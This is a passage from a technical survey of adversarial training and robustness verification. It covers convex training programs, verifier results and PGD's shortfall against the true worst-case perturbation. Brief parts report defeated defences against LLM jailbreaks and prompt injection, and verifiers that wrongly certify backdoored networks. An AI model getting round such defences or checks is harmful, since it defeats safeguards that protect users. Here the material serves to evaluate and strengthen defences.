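Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci give an example with three inputs, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), targets 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1. Only six of the eight on/off patterns can occur. Since the third input is the sum of the other two, a neuron that is on for both of them must also be on for the third, and a neuron that is off for both must also be off for the third. The optimal solution has a single non-zero vector, v = (0.86, −0.79), which is on for the first and third inputs. The predictions are 0.86, 0 and 0.07, and with half the squared error as the loss,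 the objective is about 0.129.

### Checking an ordinary training run

Pilanci and Ergen derived their program through its dual, and they note that the dual can also bound how far a network found by backpropagation is from optimal. For half the squared error, the dual is

maximise ½‖y‖² − ½‖y − λ‖² subject to |λᵀ(Xu)₊| ≤ β for every u of length at most 1

The vector λ contains one multiplier for each training input. The constraint limits how strongly any single neuron can correlate with these multipliers. When β is positive, λ = 0 satisfies the constraint strictly, so Slater's condition holds and the best lower bound equals the optimum.

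A trained network's errors on the training data are a natural choice for λ, scaled down if they break the constraint. Suppose a run on the three-input example ended with all weights at zero and an objective of 0.5. The errors are (1, 0, 0), and the neuron with u = (1, 0) correlates with them at strength 1, ten times the limit. Dividing by ten gives λ = (0.1, 0, 0) and a lower bound of 0.095. The zero network is therefore at most 0.405 above the optimum, though this doesn't prove that the run failed. The errors of the optimal network, (0.14, 0, −0.07), give a bound that matches its objective of 0.129, up to rounding.

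Wang and colleagues ran gradient descent on this example twice with five neurons. In both runs, the neurons' vectors αu were all multiples of the optimal v and added up to it. Comparing them with the convex solution therefore showed that both runs had reached the global optimum, split into several neurons.

They also proved that if training stops at a stationary point, the weights correspond to a global optimum of the convex program restricted to the patterns that the network's neurons have. (The theorem uses slightly finer patterns, which also record the inputs at which a neuron is exactly zero.) In the one-neuron example, a run that starts with a negative u never acquires the pattern in which the neuron is on. That missing pattern accounts for the whole difference between the restricted program's optimum of 1 and the full program's optimum of 0.75.

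This leads to a test for global optimality. One merges neurons that share a pattern, then checks the optimality conditions of the full program, including those for patterns that no neuron has. For each unused pattern, the conditions hold only if adding a small neuron with that pattern couldn't lower the loss by more than it raises the penalty. Monitoring gradients during training can't provide this information, because a missing neuron has no gradient. However, the test applies to ordinary training, where the inputs are fixed.

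### Why the number of patterns explodes

Each training input x divides the space of possible neuron weights in two, along the plane where xᵀu = 0. The patterns are the regions that these planes cut out. If X has rank r, their number satisfies

P ≤ 2 Σ C(n − 1, k), with k running from 0 to r − 1

where C(n − 1, k) counts the ways to choose k items from n − 1. The two sides are equal when the inputs are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments. Three inputs in two dimensions give six patterns and forty inputs give eighty, but a thousand inputs in ten dimensions give about 5 × 10²¹.

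Solving the program takes time polynomial in n for a fixed rank, but the time grows exponentially with the rank. Pilanci and Ergen cite a hardness result showing that no exact method can avoid this exponential growth, even for two neurons, unless P = NP. In practice, researchers therefore solve the program with a random sample of the patterns, which still gives a valid network and an upper bound on the optimum.

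### Keeping the pattern fixed under attack

*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) extended the program to adversarial training. This is difficult because an attacker who changes the inputs can also change the activation patterns. For instance, an input of 0.2 switches on a neuron with v = 1. If the attacker moves the input to −0.3, the neuron's output becomes zero, but the linear expression in the program gives −0.3. For an example with label −1, the program would then compute a hinge loss of 0.7 when the true loss is 1.

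Their solution is to allow only neurons whose pattern stays the same throughout every perturbation box. Suppose a neuron with vector v should be on for input xₖ. As with FGSM, the attacker does most by moving every coordinate by the full ε, which lowers (xₖ + δ)ᵀv by ε‖v‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates. The neuron stays on for the whole box exactly when xₖᵀv ≥ ε‖v‖₁. If it should be off, the same reasoning requires −xₖᵀv ≥ ε‖v‖₁. For all inputs together, the condition is

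(2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁

with the same condition for wᵢ. Each entry on the left must be at least as large as the number on the right. With v = (3, −1) and ε = 0.1, for example, the right-hand side is 0.4. The input (0.5, 0.2) gives a product of 1.3 and satisfies the condition, while (0.1, 0.2) gives only 0.1 and violates it. Geometrically, the plane on which a neuron switches between on and off must not cut through any box.

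Bai and colleagues include in the program every pattern that some perturbed version of the data can produce, which may be more patterns than the clean data can produce. The extra patterns don't affect the optimum, because a non-zero vector that meets the condition has the same pattern on the whole box. The box's centre is the clean data, so that pattern already occurs there.

### The worst perturbation in closed form

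Once the patterns are fixed, the network is linear on each box. Let θₖ be the sum of vᵢ − wᵢ over all patterns that are on for input xₖ. The output anywhere in the box is (xₖ + δ)ᵀθₖ. For the hinge loss with labels of ±1, the attacker wants to make the product of label and output as small as possible, and the best choice is

δₖ = −ε · yₖ · sign(θₖ)

This lowers the product by ε‖θₖ‖₁. The inner maximisation disappears, and adversarial training becomes

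minimise (1/n) Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖxₖᵀθₖ + ε‖θₖ‖₁) + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to the conditions on the patterns. The term ε‖θₖ‖₁ is a penalty on how strongly the output near xₖ responds to its input, and Bai and colleagues use it to explain the regularising effect of adversarial training.

On a network that meets the conditions, the gradient points the same way throughout the box, as it does for the logistic regression of Goodfellow and colleagues. Even FGSM is therefore an exact attack unless the hinge loss is flat at the clean input. The program removes uncertainty about the attack by restricting the choice to networks that are easy to attack correctly.

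Other losses need only small changes. With the squared loss, the attacker pushes the output further away from the target on the side where it already lies. The worst loss is

½(|xₖᵀθₖ − yₖ| + ε‖θₖ‖₁)²

If a prediction is 0.2 away from its target and ε‖θₖ‖₁ is 0.3, the worst error is 0.5 and the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.125. In the longer version of their work, Bai and colleagues add a form of binary cross-entropy, which they apply to twice the network's output. With labels of ±1, its worst value is

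log(1 + exp(−2yₖxₖᵀθₖ + 2ε‖θₖ‖₁))

The worst perturbation is the same as for the hinge loss. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of δ instead of the size of each coordinate, the Euclidean length of θₖ replaces ‖θₖ‖₁, and the conditions on the patterns change in the same way.

### The two-point example solved

The earlier two-neuron network had training inputs +1 and −1 with matching labels, ε = 0.5 and β = 0.1. A neuron with a positive input weight is on for +1 and off for −1, and a neuron with a negative input weight does the reverse. The condition on the patterns requires |v| ≥ 0.5|v|, which always holds.

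Let a be the size of the vector for a neuron with positive input and output weights, and b the size for a neuron with negative input and output weights. The program's two other variables would push the outputs towards the wrong labels while adding to the penalty, so they are zero at the optimum. The perturbation reduces the correct outputs from a and b to 0.5a and 0.5b, which leaves

minimise ½max(0, 1 − 0.5a) + ½max(0, 1 − 0.5b) + 0.1a + 0.1b

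The solution is a = b = 2, with a value of 0.4. The recovered neurons have weights (√2, √2) and (−√2, −√2), which give the network a slope of 2 on both sides of zero.

For the proof, give each training input a multiplier, λ₁ and λ₂, between 0 and ½. Since ½max(0, z) is at least λz for any such λ, the objective is at least

λ₁ + λ₂ + (0.1 − 0.5λ₁)a + (0.1 − 0.5λ₂)b

As a and b can't be negative, this is at least λ₁ + λ₂ whenever neither multiplier exceeds 0.2. Setting both to 0.2 proves that the program has no value below 0.4. (The earlier one-line proof used a multiplier of 0.4 on the average loss, which amounts to 0.2 for each of the two inputs.)

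In this example the program's optimum is R*, because the conditions exclude no network. A neuron without a bias term can change its pattern only at zero, and neither box contains zero.

### Why the program gives only an upper bound in general

Each feasible solution of the program corresponds to a real network, and the objective is that network's exact robust loss, including the penalty. If the network is wide enough to hold the recovered neurons, R* is therefore at most the program's optimum. But the best network may have a neuron that switches on or off inside a box, and the program excludes such networks.

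This condition can rule out a better network. Suppose the second training input moves from −1 to −0.4. Its box now runs from −0.9 to 0.1 and contains zero. The condition for that input requires 0.4|v| ≥ 0.5|v|, which forces every neuron to be zero, so the program can return only the constant network, with a loss of 1. A single neuron with output 2·max(x, 0) does better. The attacker moves the two inputs to 0.5 and 0.1, where the outputs are 1 and 0.2, so the hinge losses are 0 and 1.2. Their average of 0.6 plus a penalty of 0.2 gives a true robust loss of 0.8. The program excludes this neuron for all inputs because one training input is close to the neuron's switching point.

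The program can thus give the upper bound U in the test for failed outer minimisation. On a small CIFAR-10 task, the method of Bai and colleagues reached a lower objective than PGD training. But the dual of the robust program doesn't give the lower bound B, because its multipliers prove only that no network satisfying the conditions can do better.

The original program of Pilanci and Ergen can provide a lower bound on R* if it is used to solve the ordinary training problem on one fixed, allowed perturbation of the whole training set. No weights have a true robust loss below their loss on those perturbed inputs, so the optimum of this problem is at most R*, for networks of any width. In the modified example, training on the unperturbed inputs gives a lower bound of 0.35, and training on 0.5 with label +1 and 0.1 with label −1 gives 0.8. The single neuron above attains a robust loss of 0.8,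 so R* is exactly 0.8, even though the robust program gives 1.

Such a bound won't always reach R*, because it fixes the perturbation before the weights are chosen, while a real attacker sees the weights first. If different weights have different worst perturbations, there may be no single perturbed training set on which all weights do badly.

### Relaxations that bound only the attack

Convex optimisation also has an older use in certified training, where a linear or semidefinite program can provide the upper bound on the inner maximum. Linear programs have linear objectives and constraints. Semidefinite programs can also require a symmetric matrix M to be positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z.

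A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU that the attacker might switch on or off with a larger region with straight edges. If a neuron's input can lie between −1 and 1, a common choice allows any output between the ReLU curve and the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). An input of 0 could then give an output as high as 0.5, though the real neuron gives 0. Since the attacker maximises over this larger region, the relaxed maximum is never below the true one. By weak duality, any values of the dual multipliers give an upper bound on the relaxed maximum, so training doesn't have to solve the relaxation exactly.

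A low loss from these methods can be trusted, but a high loss may only reflect failed optimisation, because the network's weights still multiply each other across layers and the training problem remains non-convex. For example, when ε = 0 the attacker can't change anything, so the relaxation is exact and the method reduces to ordinary training, which can get stuck even with a single neuron. Bai and colleagues also object that the analysis can become too conservative when relaxations stack up over several layers.

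The robust convex program of Bai and colleagues is loose for a different reason than a relaxation. It computes the attack exactly but restricts the weights, whereas a relaxation allows all weights but overestimates the attack. Both can prove an upper bound on R*, but only the convex program comes with a proof that the optimiser has found the best weights among those allowed.

### An exact program for polynomial activations

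Kuelbs and colleagues avoid the restriction on weights by changing the network. In place of ReLU units, they use the polynomial

σ(t) = 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47

whose coefficients make it approximate a ReLU. Each neuron's input weights must have length 1, and the penalty is β times the sum of the absolute output weights. The attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most r.

There are no activation patterns, because the polynomial has no kink. The output of one neuron is

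0.09·xᵀ(uuᵀ)x + 0.5·uᵀx + 0.47

This is quadratic in u but linear in the entries of u and the matrix uuᵀ. Summing these entries over the neurons with positive output weights, with each neuron's entries multiplied by its α, gives a positive semidefinite matrix Z with d + 1 rows, where d is the number of input coordinates. The neurons with negative output weights give a second matrix Z′ in the same way. The network's output is linear in Z and Z′, and the penalty is β times the sum of their bottom-right entries. An earlier decomposition method turns the optimal matrices back into neurons. The number of neurons is the sum of the matrices' ranks, so it is at most 2(d + 1).

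The attack is a search for the lowest point of a quadratic function on a ball, and this can be non-convex. With a single input coordinate and r = 1, suppose the product of label and output is

q(δ) = 1 + 0.5δ − δ²

The lowest value is −0.5, at δ = −1. A gradient attack that starts above δ = 0.25 moves the other way and ends at δ = 1, where q is 0.5, so it would report a correct classification. But an identity proves the true minimum:

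q(δ) + 0.5 = 0.25(1 + δ)² + 1.25(1 − δ²)

Both terms on the right are nonnegative for δ between −1 and 1, so q is at least −0.5 there. Here 1.25 is a multiplier for the limit on the attacker. The S-procedure theorem guarantees that such a multiplier exists for every quadratic function on a ball, in any number of dimensions. The condition that the multiplier works is a semidefinite constraint, so the training program can include one for each training example.

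The result is a semidefinite program that optimises the weights and certifies the worst perturbation at the same time. Kuelbs and colleagues prove that its optimum equals that of the non-convex robust problem if the network has at least as many neurons as the sum of the two ranks. They use duality to show that the program's optimum can't be higher, and the decomposition into neurons to show that it can't be lower.

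For these networks the program therefore gives R* exactly, and its dual can certify a lower bound that holds for all weights. This value doesn't apply to a ReLU network, which can represent different functions and has a different penalty. The semidefinite program also takes a lot of computation when the inputs are large. A full CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so each of the two matrices would have over nine million entries, and every training example would add a constraint on another matrix of the same size.

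## How far training attacks fall short of the true worst case

Kuelbs and colleagues obtain the exact worst perturbation during training, but only for networks with polynomial activations. For an ordinary ReLU network, one can look for it after training, once the weights are fixed, using a verifier, a program that proves statements about all allowed perturbations of an input at once. Together, an attack and a verifier put an upper bound on the inner gap.

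### A bracket around the true robust loss

If a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation pushes the average loss above some value V(θ), then

A(θ) ≤ R(θ) ≤ V(θ)

and the inner gap is at most V(θ) − A(θ).

Verifiers usually work with margins. Let mⱼ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of wrong class j. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ)), so if a verifier proves that mⱼ is at least bⱼ for every allowed perturbation, the loss is at most

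log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−bⱼ))

With three classes and proven margins of 2 and 3, the upper bound on the loss is 0.17. If the attack reached a loss of 0.12 on the same input, its inner gap is at most 0.05. With more than two classes, the bound can be too high even if every bⱼ is exact, because different perturbations may minimise different margins.

Most published results count errors rather than measure the loss. An image is vulnerable if someone has found an allowed perturbation that causes a mistake, robust if a verifier has proved that none exists, and undecided otherwise. The true robust error therefore lies between the vulnerable share and the sum of the vulnerable and undecided shares. Error counts constrain the loss only loosely, because each mistake adds at least 0.69 to the total, while a proof that the answer stays correct only limits the loss on that image to 2.30 for ten classes. The studies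 below also use test images, whereas R(θ) refers to the training data, but they still show how well the attacks search.

### How exact verification works

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned verification into a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input x can lie anywhere from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. A variable a, equal to 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is on, and the output y must satisfy

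y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

These constraints force y to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal x when a is 1. The program also contains the linear steps between layers, the limits on the perturbation, and the requirement that some wrong class score higher than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and proving that no solution exists proves robustness.

Letting *a* take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem much easier to solve but allows outputs that the real neuron can't produce. The result is the linear relaxation used in certified training, as Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) prove in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*.

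A small example shows how the methods differ. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin between two classes be

m(x) = 0.3 − max(x, 0) + max(2x, 0)

The lowest margin is 0.3, at zero and everywhere below it. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent and give −0.7. The linear relaxation gives −0.2, because at x = 0 it lets the first neuron output 0.5. Neither bound proves that the answer stays correct. But if the verifier splits the range at zero, neither neuron changes state within either half, so the bounds become exact and both equal 0.3. The upper bound on the loss is 1.10 with interval bounds, 0.80 with the linear relaxation and 0.55 after the split. An attack would also find a loss of 0.55.

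This is branch and bound, which quickly computes a bound, splits the problem where the bound is inconclusive, and repeats. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, can split either the input region or the states of neurons. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor.

Verification time depends mainly on how many neurons can change state within the perturbation set, since each one can double the number of cases. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. One came from certified training with a linear relaxation and the other from PGD training. In the first, an average of 121 ReLUs could not be proved to stay on or off, and verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. In the second, the averages were 546 ReLUs and 136 seconds.

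A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. With a time limit, even a complete verifier leaves some images undecided.

### Exact answers on small networks

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how close a gradient attack comes to the smallest change that causes a chosen mistake. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 neurons each, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. For each of ten images, they tried to make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits. They started with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses many gradient steps to find a small successful change. They then used Reluplex, an exact solver, to find the size of the smallest possible change to within 0.001.

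On a version of the network trained with PGD, the solver finished 81 of the 90 cases. The largest pixel change the attack needed averaged 0.211, while the true minimum averaged 0.193. In many cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the attack found. Gradient descent had often started by moving away from the best solution. Random steps before the search didn't help much, but a small step towards the known optimum did, so the attack had failed to enter the right region. This supports the worry that random restarts can repeatedly miss the worst perturbation.

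An excess distance matters only at some values of ε. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is 0.193 away and the attack can find one only at 0.211. The attack fails at ε = 0.2, so the image looks robust, but it succeeds at ε = 0.3. Attacks are therefore likely to miss mainly images whose nearest adversarial example lies just inside the perturbation set.

The same experiment confirmed that adversarial training had worked. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both the ordinary and the PGD-trained network, the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a result that holds against every possible attack. In seven of those cases, though, the nearest adversarial example moved closer, by 12.8% on average. The attack fell short by about the same proportion on both networks (12% and 11%), so PGD training had not inflated the robustness that a gradient attack measures. The sample is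 tiny, and the attack was not the one used in training.

Tjeng and colleagues measured errors at a fixed ε for larger networks on the whole MNIST test set. The table gives the error rates in percent. All its convolutional networks have the same architecture.

| Network and training | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | True robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, PGD | 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 |
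| Convolutional, PGD | 0.1 | 0.96 | 4.10 | 4.21 to 7.21 |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 |

For the fully connected network, which has two layers of 200 neurons, PGD understated the error by only 0.71 percentage points. But that error includes the over 4% of digits that the network misclassified without an attack. PGD missed about 12% of the digits that the network classified correctly but an attacker could make it misclassify. For the certified networks, this share rises from 11% at ε = 0.1 to 43% at ε = 0.4.

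The convolutional network trained with PGD shows why an upper bound is needed. The verifier found adversarial examples for only 0.11 percentage points more of the digits than PGD did, but it ran out of time on another 3% of the digits. Depending on how many of those have adversarial examples, PGD missed between 3% and half of the correctly classified digits that an attacker could make the network misclassify.

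As expected, PGD's success rate fell sharply for images whose nearest adversarial example was at a distance close to ε. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to make a network appear robust, by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible near the edge of the perturbation set. PGD training might produce the same effect unintentionally, since it corrects the mistakes PGD finds and leaves the others. The fully connected network shows little sign of this, but the test was lenient because the network was trained with ε = 0.15 and 200 attack steps, then evaluated at ε = 0.1.

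### What verifiers can handle now

By 2026, verifiers could prove some properties of very large networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters. The properties covered input changes ranging from a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN came first overall that year and in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

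Results on smaller image networks were more mixed. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 cases for two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, proving 127 robust and finding counterexamples for 33. Vibecheck settled 178 of 200 cases on a similar network for TinyImageNet. These shares are not verified accuracies, because the benchmark organisers had removed images that a simple method could verify.

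Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Liao and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN up to 2,000 seconds per image on several networks:

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Proved robust | Not broken by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 500 | 0.026 | 40% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 2/255 | 42% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 107,496 | 8/255 | 25% | 25% |

The true robust accuracy of the smallest network could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, yet the verifier settled every case on a ResNet with over 200 times as many ReLUs. The ResNet was trained with a method that makes networks easy to verify but left it with a clean accuracy of only 29%. CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained network with two million parameters, is more typical of adversarial training. It classifies 62% of images correctly under an attack, and a fifth of all images remain undecided.

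Raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of images proved robust only from 34% to 42% on CNN-B-Adv, and from 33% to 40% on the smallest network. Liao and colleagues made more progress by changing the method. They run α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images, then solve many small mixed-integer programs on the rest, using exact 0–1 variables only for the few ReLUs that seem most important. Across the difficult networks, this reduced the undecided share from 20–58% to 8–15% and took an average of 46 to 420 seconds per image.

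Certified training can narrow the range further. Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks trained this way, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, α,β-CROWN proved 35.5% of the images robust and timed out on 1.3%, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. For a wider network at ε = 2/255, 14.3% of the images timed out, so the range is 60.3% to 74.6%.

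When perturbations are limited by Euclidean length, the two bounds can nearly meet without an exact solver. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines fast linear bounds with ideas from semidefinite programming. On the first 200 test images, it usually proved almost as many images robust as PGD had failed to break, so PGD could have missed very few breakable images. The networks were trained to respond only weakly to changes in their input, which makes them easier to verify. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) raised the verified accuracy on the same networks by a further 2% to 11.5%, with larger gains on networks trained without this restriction.

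### Counterexamples that PGD misses

The competition also provides a way to measure PGD on many kinds of network. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples only with PGD, so comparing its results with those of the best tools shows what PGD missed. In many of the benchmarks, at least one tool settled every case, so the total number of counterexamples is known. The table shows four examples:

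| Benchmark | Properties with a counterexample | Found by PGD |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| MalBeWare, malware classifiers | 29 | 29 |
| ReluSplitter, networks altered to be harder to verify | 24 | 24 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 47 | 38 |

The safeNLP result is the most relevant, because those networks had undergone adversarial training with a version of PGD. The attack missed none of the counterexamples, but the networks are tiny, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. But PGD missed nearly a fifth of the counterexamples on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs, so a small input space doesn't guarantee an easy search.

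On larger image networks, PGD found all 33 known counterexamples for CIFAR-100 and 35 of 39 for TinyImageNet. This evidence is weaker because the best tools left 40 and 22 cases undecided, respectively. Many verifiers also begin with PGD themselves, so the known counterexamples are disproportionately ones that PGD can find. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which tested convolutional networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, some of them adversarially trained, the opening PGD attack in α,β-CROWN found every counterexample that the tool reported. This could mean that PGD missed very little or that branch and bound could not find what PGD missed.

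A benchmark of small vision transformers gives stronger evidence in favour of PGD. It uses two networks trained mainly with PGD, and excludes CIFAR-10 images that were easy to verify or that PGD could break at ε = 1/255 with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Of the 200 images left, α,β-CROWN proved 123 robust and could not settle the other 77, for which no tool found a counterexample. So for at least 123 difficult images, PGD failed because there was no adversarial example to find. But this PGD search was much more thorough than is practical during training.

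The gap between what an attack finds and the true worst case can also be nearly total. SoundnessBench contains networks whose designers hid counterexamples from PGD and similar attacks. SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 among the 60 cases. Ordinary training may never produce such networks, but they prove that a network can make many mistakes even when PGD finds none.

### When the verifier is wrong

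An upper bound is only as reliable as the software that computes it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 cases as robust, 77 more than the overall winner. The organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's creators had already removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples.

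*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested verifiers on networks with hidden backdoors. Two complete methods in the α,β-CROWN framework correctly reported 0% robust accuracy for one backdoor but wrongly reported 97% of the images as safe for every other backdoor. Such errors arise partly because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its numbers in ways that can depend on the software and hardware. Ladner and colleagues therefore check every counterexample in one fixed software environment.

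Running an attack and a verifier together can catch some errors. If the attack finds a loss above the verifier's upper bound, at least one of the two programs has an error.

### Image models beyond the reach of verifiers

For most large adversarially trained image networks, verifiers leave too many images undecided to give a useful upper bound, so researchers compare the training attack with a stronger one instead. The difference between the two attacks' results is a lower bound on the inner gap.

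AutoAttack is the usual choice for evaluating robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two versions of AutoPGD, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack. They tested more than 50 published models with it, and for all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

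The drop was smaller for standard PGD training. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group is 50.0% accurate under the seven-step PGD attack used in training and about 44% accurate under AutoAttack. So at least one in nine of the images that withstood the seven-step attack was not robust. Twenty steps of PGD had already reduced the accuracy to 45.8%, so most of the known shortfall came from stopping the attack after seven steps.

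RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. This is a large improvement on the 2017 network's 44%, but both figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

AutoAttack can also stop too soon. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reports long runs in which two of AutoAttack's components found their best result for most images only after the default step limit. Even limits of 500 steps for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet could be too low. The paper recommends estimating the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, instead of only testing a fixed ε. These estimates would also show for how many images that change is close to ε, where the exact studies found that PGD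 is least reliable.

### Attackers that search over text or play games

Verifying a language model against all possible texts is far harder than verifying an image network against small pixel changes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of twenty pieces, and one text cannot be turned into another through small, continuous changes.

The safeNLP benchmark avoids this problem by verifying a small classifier that receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. Its creators generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof for the box covers all of these rewordings, but other rewordings may fall outside it. A counterexample inside the box also may not correspond to any real sentence. The count of 662 counterexamples is exact for the boxes, but the number of sentences that could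 fool the classifier may be quite different.

For large language models and game-playing programs, no verifier gives a useful upper bound on the worst case. The best available test is to freeze the trained model and start a new search against it. The new search can concentrate on one fixed target, whereas the attacker used in training has a limited budget and faces a model that keeps changing. If the new attacker succeeds more often than the old one under the same rules, the increase is a lower bound on how far the old attacker fell short. If the new search fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search.

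Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Earlier work had shown that adversaries trained against a particular superhuman program could beat it. The paper examines three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three. The repeated rounds most resemble ordinary adversarial training. Success against the adversaries met in training didn't carry over to a new one, even though most of the effective new attacks belonged to the same broad family as the old ones.

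Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They retested 12 published defences against attempts to make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. Only some of the defences involve adversarial training, while others rely on prompts or filters. The results are therefore mainly evidence of how far the original evaluations fell short, and only indirect evidence about attacks used in training.

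## How low the robust training loss can go

Even if a verifier proved that a network's true robust loss was exactly 0.45, we would still need to know whether other weights could achieve a lower loss to tell whether training had failed. Researchers can answer part of this question from the data, without training a network. When an attacker can make differently labelled examples identical, some loss is unavoidable for every network, and researchers can compute how much.

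### Examples that an attacker can merge

Suppose one training example of class A lies at 0 and one of class B at 0.8, and the attacker can move each by up to ε = 0.5. The attacker can then move both to 0.4. If a classifier gives class A probability p there, its loss is at least −log p on the first example and −log(1 − p) on the second. The average of these two bounds is lowest at p = ½, where it is log 2, or about 0.69, so no classifier can have a lower average loss. At ε = 0.3 the ranges the attacker can reach from the two examples no longer meet, and the unavoidable loss is zero.

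If ε is 0.5 again and we add a second class-B example at −0.8, the class-A example conflicts with both class-B examples. If the classifier guarantees the class-A example a probability of q, it can guarantee each class-B example at most 1 − q. The average loss is then at least (−log q − 2 log(1 − q))/3, which has a minimum of 0.64 at q = ⅓.

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, extended this calculation to whole datasets with two classes. They draw an edge between two differently labelled examples whenever their perturbation sets overlap, then solve

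minimise −(1/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ, with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1 for every example and qᵢ + qⱼ ≤ 1 for every edge

The problem is convex, and they prove that some classifier attains its optimum. The optimal value is a lower bound on R* for every architecture, so it can serve as B in the test for a weak attack. The bound remains valid if training includes a penalty on the weights, since a penalty can only add to the loss.

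To bound the number of errors instead of the loss, we solve a matching problem, choosing as many conflicting pairs as possible without using any example twice. The attacker can perturb both examples in a pair to the same input, so any classifier that gives one answer per input makes at least one error per pair. With two classes, the lowest possible number of errors equals the number of pairs in the largest matching. In the example with three inputs, both conflicts involve the class-A example, so the matching has one pair and the lowest possible error rate is one third.

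The same calculation is a case of optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another with the lowest average penalty. Here, the penalty for moving an example onto one of the other class is 0 if their perturbation sets overlap and 1 otherwise. For two classes of equal size, the lowest error is (1 − C)/2, where C is the lowest average penalty. If at most half of the examples can move without penalty, C is 0.5 and every classifier has an error of at least 25%.

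With three or more classes, pairs may not be enough. Take one example from each of three classes, at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.8, and let the attacker move each by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. Every pair overlaps, but no point is within reach of all three. A classifier can split its probability evenly between the two candidates in each overlap, for an expected error of one half. With sides of 1.7, the attacker can move all three to the centre, and the error rises to at least two thirds. (For the usual boxes this distinction disappears, because boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point.)

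Dai and colleagues therefore add a constraint for every group of examples that the attacker can merge. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean ε of 4, computing the bound took about three minutes with pairs and almost three hours with groups of three, and did not finish in a day with groups of four. But the larger groups rarely affect the bound. At ε = 3, adding the 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four did not change it.

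### How close training came to the bound

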